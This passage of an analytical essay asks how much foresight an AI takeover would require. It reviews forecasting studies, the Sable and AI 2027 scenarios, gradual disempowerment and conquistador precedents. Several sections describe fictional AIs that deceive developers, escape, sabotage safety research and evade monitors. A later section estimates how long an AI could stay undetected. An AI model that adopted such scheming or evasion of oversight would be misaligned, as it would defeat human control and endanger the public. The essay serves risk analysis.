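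Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 families from the same study to find the source of the limit (*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, 2024). Some important events happened after the last survey, and the surveys had missed other things that mattered. A model may also fail to learn a pattern because it has too few examples. An AI could reduce the last two problems with more data, but it could only account for later events by revising its forecast once they had happened.

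The near tie between AI and professionals in 2026 could mean that both are close to the limit of what anyone could know about the questions, or only to the limit of what they can learn from public sources. An AI with access to a government's private messages could forecast some of that government's decisions much better than any contestant, even if it reasoned no better.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

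In April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that people already perform close to the best possible level at some important tasks, because much of the remaining error comes from randomness in the world. Forecasting was one of their two test cases. They predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans worked in teams and had simple automated tools.

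The results so far are consistent with that prediction. The best bots have matched a team of professionals but haven't clearly beaten it, and ForecastBench's results also fit a tie better than an AI lead. Both contests test the prediction only roughly, because many of their questions are unrelated to geopolitics.

Even so, the bots went from a clear defeat in the second quarter of 2025 to a near tie in spring 2026. If their scores stay level with the professionals' for several years while the underlying models improve, that will be good evidence for a ceiling near human level, at least on questions like these. If the bots pull ahead, the ceiling must be higher than Narayanan and Kapoor thought. The change between spring and summer 2026 was too small to show which is happening.

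Their more recent position relies less on a limit to what AI can do. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They argue that how fast society changes will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on those abilities. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Forecasting questions have clear answers once the event is over, so strong results in forecasting contests don't refute this view.

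### Strategic surprise

Joel Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence policy, argues in *Myth of the AI Oracle* (2026) that AI can't end strategic surprise. Intelligence agencies often lack the data they need, especially about closed countries such as North Korea, and adversaries plant false information. Before the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, it went 38 days without sending spy planes over the island. The Soviets had never done anything like putting offensive missiles in Cuba, so analysts concluded that there were none there. Brenner thinks a system trained only on the past would tend to make the same mistake.

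Other surprises happen because people ignore good evidence. In 1973, Israel's military intelligence chief was certain that Egypt wouldn't cross the Suez Canal, despite ample signs that it would. Brenner writes that AI can't make closed-minded people open to evidence, and that a more humanlike AI would have its own biases and point of view, so events could surprise it too. He also expects rival governments to use competing AI systems and react to one another's moves.

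Brenner argues convincingly that surprise will continue, but several of his examples don't show that a better forecaster would fail. The evidence about Egypt was available, and an AI that weighed it properly might have given a useful warning. In Cuba, the lack of precedent justified a low probability of missiles, but even a 10% chance would have been a good reason to send the reconnaissance planes back.

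Brenner's argument supports a limit on everyone's foresight, but it doesn't establish whether an AI attempting a takeover or the defenders would suffer more from that limit. If defenders can't eliminate surprise, an AI could exploit that, as Japan did at Pearl Harbor. American officers had refused to run a war game of such an attack because it seemed too improbable. But Pearl Harbor didn't win the war for Japan, and an AI could also be surprised by the defenders' response.

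### From forecasting to strategy

Forecasting contests supply the questions, but a strategist has to work out which questions matter and then needs forecasts of what would happen under each possible plan. Alexander calls forecasts of how likely one event is if another happens "conditional". Around November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters.

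Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead someone who has to act. In Alexander's example, a party wins an election because the economy is already bad. The economy may well be bad the following year too, but that doesn't mean the victory caused it. A strategist needs to know the effect of their own action, but history contains only one version of events. The institute is therefore testing AI on the strategy game Freeciv, in which researchers can reload the same position, change one thing and see what happens.

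The outcomes in contest questions, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver, also rarely depend on the forecaster. A powerful actor's forecast can change the event it predicts, which can make a useful warning look like a mistake. If an official gives an attack an 80% chance and then prevents it, the forecast gets a poor Brier score of 0.64. In a discussion reported by Harvard Kennedy School, the security expert Juliette Kayyem instead called the harm avoided "the standard of success".

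*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a theory of forecasts that influence what they predict. Suppose the published chance of a fuel shortage affects how many people hoard fuel, so that if the forecast is p, the true chance of a shortage is 0.2 + 0.5p. A forecast of 20% raises the chance to 30%, a revised forecast of 30% raises it to 35%, and further revisions settle at 40%, where the forecast is correct. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated revision settles down in this way under fairly general conditions, provided the forecast doesn't affect the outcome too strongly.

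However, an incorrect forecast can score better than the correct one. The correct forecast of 40% has an expected Brier score of 0.24. A forecast of zero reduces hoarding, which lowers the chance of a shortage to 20% and improves the expected score to 0.20. The second forecast is less accurate about the probability but makes the outcome more predictable. A strategist who cares about fuel rather than scores would have an even better reason to announce a forecast of zero.

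Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, measure how much a company can change people's behaviour by changing its algorithm. A company with little of this power has to learn what people already want, while one with a lot of it can also profit by steering them. Contest forecasters likewise have little power over the events they predict, so their scores don't measure the ability to steer events. That ability could make a powerful AI much more effective than its forecasting record suggests.

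Until an AI gained that kind of power, it would be in nearly the same position as the contestants. As its influence grew, its actions would change how people behaved, so forecasts based on a world where no AI was trying to take control might fail when the AI most depended on them.

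## How much foresight takeover scenarios and past conquests required

If an AI's forecasts failed partway through a takeover, the harm to its plan would depend on what the plan required it to foresee. Published scenarios help show what a plan might require, because their writers had to decide what the AI knows at each step and what it does when something goes wrong. But the scenarios show only what their writers assume, and an AI's success in a scenario is not evidence that a real AI would succeed.

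The story of the boxed AI whose single remark leads to everyone's death requires the most foresight, because the AI has to predict every step before it speaks and can't correct anything afterwards. But Heninger and Johnson, writing for AI Impacts, know the story only from "oral tradition", so refuting it doesn't refute the published scenarios.

### Bostrom's four phases

Bostrom's sketch has four phases, and the secret preparation and open action are the last two. In the first two, according to *Superintelligence 8*, researchers build an AI that helps to improve itself, and the AI then takes over that work and becomes superintelligent. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation, so an AI with the strategizing superpower would already plan better than all its opponents together. The sketch therefore assumes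 a large lead in foresight and can't show that an AI could gain one.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted that a lead in intelligence would bring a matching lead in power. Bostrom had pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size made humans far more powerful than other animals. Davis replied that a much larger increase came before humans appeared and had no such effect. He suggested that a superintelligence might surpass people as an elephant surpasses a mouse, without gaining the kind of power that people have over mice.

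According to the profile *Nick Bostrom* (2018), Bostrom also assumes that the AI's plan would have no weaknesses people could detect. This resembles efficiency in Arbital's sense, but an efficient plan could still fail if both the AI and its opponents misjudged how the public would react to something unprecedented.

### The story of Sable

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares devote three chapters of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, to a fictional AI called Sable. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, Sable deceives its developer, escapes, uses many instances of itself to gather resources, and hinders rival AI projects. It then causes a pandemic that leaves people dependent on it, and becomes a full superintelligence three years after the story begins.

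Sable's first forecast reaches only a day ahead. During an overnight test, it expects its developer to train it further the next day, as is routine, and acts to influence its later versions. It could also prove the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproved when the book appeared, but it holds back because a proof "would earn Sable more attention than it wants," according to a passage quoted in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

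Sable spends the following months trying several approaches at once and changes course when some fail. It finds that it can't yet improve itself without altering its own goals, and that it can't reach some military laboratories. This closed-loop planning needs only rough forecasts.

The pandemic requires much better predictions, because Sable can't undo it and still depends on infrastructure that people run. People might not hand over more work to AI if the disease did too little harm, and the power stations and chip factories that Sable needs might stop if it did too much. The outbreak also depends on a distracted security monitor, neighbours who play the bagpipes on a dare, and a researcher who blames his symptoms on stress. This is the closest any of these scenarios comes to the boxed AI's chain of events.

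Yudkowsky and Soares don't defend such details as predictions. They describe the plot as one arbitrary route among many to the same outcome (If Anyone Builds It, *Why did you pick this setup?*). They also say they deliberately chose a slow version that readers could follow (If Anyone Builds It, *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*).

Having many routes to takeover helps only if they don't share a weakness. If every route requires the AI to stay undetected at first, and it has a 30% chance of doing so, its overall chance of success can't exceed 30%.

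Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, argues that Sable stays undetected because the story's defenders are so inattentive. The developer does no real safety testing, intelligence agencies blame human hackers for Sable's attacks, and nobody suspects an AI during a plague that lasts for years. Kraus suggests that cheap AI monitors could make secret scheming harder. This objection doesn't depend on any limit to prediction, because Sable could forecast its opponents perfectly and still fail if they watched closely enough.

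### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems do most of its research. The scenario has two endings, and humanity dies in the one where the race with China continues.

The AI's secrecy fails early in this scenario. Monitors find signs that Agent-4, which wants to build a successor loyal to itself, is sabotaging safety research. Someone leaks the news, and the public is furious. But the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is only two months behind, so a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. If two members had voted the other way, the plan would probably have ended there. Agent-4 wins in this ending. In the other, according to AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 is misaligned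 and shuts it down, even though it has the same foresight in both endings.

After the vote, Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to make the world safe for Agent-4, with "details to be figured out along the way". Agent-5 mainly has to predict what will reassure the committee and senior officials, and it can learn from the company's internal messages. It considers an open coup at the end of 2027 but rejects the idea because people could probably still switch it off. Instead it makes itself useful, gains control of factories and weapons, and reaches an agreement with its Chinese counterpart. Their joint successor attacks in mid-2030, when people can no longer resist.

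None of this requires exceptional insight into people. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues write that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. They may underrate how much the plot depends on officials who want to believe the AI is safe, but they aren't relying on near-complete prediction.

### Losing control without a plan

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control even if no AI tried to take it. Workers receive about 60% of US national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so businesses need people as both workers and customers. If AI does the work more cheaply, companies that keep human staff lose to those that don't. Wages then shrink, and the economy responds less to what people want. Governments that tax AI profits instead of wages have less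 reason to listen to citizens, while AI-driven companies can spend their growing wealth on influencing policy.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this kind of risk as unintentional and caused by many agents. Limits on an AI's foresight can't prevent it, because it requires no plan. Limits on people's foresight may even make it more likely, since people would have to recognise a slow loss of influence in time to stop it. But it needn't give any single AI a decisive strategic advantage, so it is a different route to disaster rather than a counterexample to the argument about planning.

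Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but omit feedback that would correct the problem, such as organised opposition. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but expect competition to displace those who resist. This is plausible for a single company but much less certain for a government that can set rules for all its companies, or for several governments acting together.

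Yudkowsky and Soares sketch a mixture of the two kinds of scenario, in which AI gradually spreads through the economy until AIs acting together could take control from people if they tried. The AIs would only have to recognise that they had reached that point, not plan how to get there.

### The steps most exposed to limits on prediction

None of these authors lists the foresight that their scenario requires, so the entries below are inferences from the plots.

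| Scenario | What the AI must predict | How far ahead | How accurately | Whether it can correct errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxed AI | Every reaction in a long chain | From the remark to the catastrophe | Almost perfectly | No |
| Bostrom's phases | What would arouse suspicion, and how the world would respond to open action | Unspecified | Better than its opponents | Yes during preparation, perhaps not after a first strike |
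| Sable | The developer's routines, then the effects of a pandemic | A day at first, later months or years | Roughly at first, much better for the pandemic | Yes before the pandemic, less so afterwards |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | What will reassure officials, and when resistance has become hopeless | Mostly weeks or months, within a plan lasting over two years | Well enough to avoid a shutdown | Yes, until the final attack |
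| Gradual disempowerment | Nothing beyond its ordinary work | As far as that work requires | Well enough to compete | It has no takeover plan to correct |

Staying undetected is one of the riskiest steps, but an AI needs to do it only until its opponents can no longer act on what they learn. How long that takes varies greatly between scenarios. Sable goes unsuspected for about three years. If the risk of exposure were a constant 1% a month, an AI would stay hidden that long 70% of the time, and at 5% a month only 16% of the time. In *AI 2027*, people probably lose their last chance to regain control at the end of 2027, about three months after they catch Agent-4. Even at 5% a month, an AI would get through three months without further exposure 86% of the time.

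Yampolskiy's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* describes the longest plan. The AI would spend years or decades gaining trust and making people dependent on it before doing anything openly hostile. If the risk of exposure were 1% a month, it would have only a 9% chance of staying undetected for 20 years. The risk might be far lower if the AI behaved well throughout, because there would be little to discover. But the AI would also have to expect that no rival AI would overtake it while it waited.

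The other step vulnerable to limits on prediction is an attack that has to work the first time. The AI in *AI 2027* reduces the need for an accurate forecast by waiting until it is overwhelmingly strong. Sable acts while it still depends on people, partly because it fears competing AIs. So competition can force an AI to act before it has enough power to make up for poor foresight. In the AI Futures Project's newer scenario, two rivals are only one month behind OpenBrain, which leaves far less time to wait. Kraus adds that billions of capable AI agents might exist before the first superintelligence. They could hinder a takeover if they stayed on people's side, or make it easier if they joined in.

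### Three conquests with little information

The New Atlantis' *AI Can’t Beat Stupid* mocks the idea of a villain with a brilliant mind who can't do anything physical without machines or accomplices. Kokotajlo, one of the writers of *AI 2027*, thinks that history makes such a villain less absurd. He describes three small forces that relied heavily on local allies in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*:

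| Commander | Force | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés | About 500 men in 1519 | The Aztec empire, with several million people | Took the capital in 1521 |
| Francisco Pizarro | 168 soldiers in 1532 | The larger Inca empire | Captured the emperor at their first meeting; Spanish control was complete by 1572 |
| Afonso de Albuquerque | Usually about 1,000 Europeans | Ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean | Largely carried out a plan of 1506 by 1513 |

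Cortés had heard rumours of a rich empire but knew little about its weapons or tactics. Pizarro and Afonso were better informed, but they too had to learn about local conflicts as they went. Kokotajlo writes in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that the conquistadors gained power step by step, and each victory brought allies for the next battle. Native allies eventually made up about 98% of Cortés's army.

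These cases are strong evidence against the premise that a plan for domination needs nearly complete prediction. One empire conquered by people who knew so little about it is enough to show that conquest on that scale doesn't require it. But none of the three conquerors gained a decisive strategic advantage, because other great powers remained that they couldn't have defeated.

Kokotajlo attributes the conquistadors' success to somewhat better technology combined with diplomatic and strategic skill. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training would have conquered Mexico, even though they would have known the country far better. The Spanish and Portuguese had practice at conquering unfamiliar places, whereas their opponents had never faced anything similar. The Inca emperor let Pizarro approach and apparently didn't expect a kidnapping. If this explanation is right,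 the conquests depended on relative foresight, particularly on knowing a move that the other side hadn't considered. Kokotajlo concedes that no AI would have experience of taking over the world, and only suggests that greater intelligence might have the same effect as experience.

### Disease and local allies

In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, Matthew Barnett argued that disease was the main cause of the American conquests. Smallpox reached the Incas before Pizarro did, killed their emperor and his heir, and led to a civil war. It also struck the Aztecs before Cortés's final assault. If Barnett is right, the Spanish owed much of their success to luck they hadn't foreseen and couldn't have planned for.

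Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Afonso's victories, and that Cortés had seized the Aztec emperor and found important allies before smallpox arrived. He also argued that even if an epidemic made an empire 90% weaker, a force that had seemed to beat an opponent 10,000 times its size would still have beaten one 1,000 times its size. Barnett answered that a society that loses 90% of its people may stop functioning, rather than carry on with a tenth of its strength. Kokotajlo thought the death toll at the time was closer to half. Their disagreement is partly about how well the survivors could organise a defence, which troop ratios don't measure.

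Another objection is that the Spanish relied on native armies. Other commenters pointed out that rival peoples in the region were already looking for allies against one another. Cortés commanded about 1,000 Spaniards in the final assault, alongside at least 80,000 native warriors, so one could also describe the conquest as a regional war in which a small foreign group ended up in power. This makes the Spanish look less formidable, but an AI with few resources of its own might also win by helping one group of people against another, if its allies failed to foresee what it would do afterwards.

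### The plan to arrest Cortés

During the same campaign, a Spanish plan to arrest Cortés failed badly. His expedition was illegal, and the Spanish authorities sent a force about twice the size of his own to stop him. It had similar weapons and did not need to win over an unfamiliar population. Cortés left 200 men to guard the captive emperor, marched to the coast with the rest, and defeated the new arrivals in a surprise attack. The survivors joined his army and made it stronger.

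The force's commanders had evidently misjudged what Cortés would do, and they did not get a second attempt. Their defeat shows that a party with greater resources can lose to a surprise, a risk that applies to an AI planning a single strike as much as to its opponents.

Cortés's own plan failed soon afterwards. He had been ruling the Aztec capital through the captive emperor, but the inhabitants began to rebel while he was away. After he returned, they besieged him and his men, who fought their way out at night with heavy losses. The survivors were saved because the city of Tlaxcala took them in and became their ally. Cortés recovered from a serious error, as a closed-loop planner should, but his recovery depended on other people's decision. If Tlaxcala had turned him away, the conquest might have failed.

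Much of the evidence about these decisions comes from the victors. Gardiner writes in *The Aztec Empire* that Spanish accounts recast the conquest as a just war and portrayed the native population as childlike. These accounts may therefore exaggerate how cunning the Spanish were and how naive their opponents were.

### Why the conquests don't give a success rate

Kokotajlo denies that he picked only convenient cases. He expected to find a third conquest like those of Cortés and Pizarro, and found Afonso's after a short search. This is some evidence of a pattern, but a search for similar successes was unlikely to turn up failures.

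When later asked about failed conquistadors, Kokotajlo guessed that between six and twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little, and died of starvation or something similar. He said this nearly happened to Cortés and Pizarro too. If those parties count as failures, the two successes in the Americas came from 8 to 14 expeditions, a rate of 14% to 25%. If only expeditions that reached a great empire count, both succeeded. Even if Kokotajlo's three cases were a random sample, a true success rate of only 37% would produce three successes out of three about 5% of the time.
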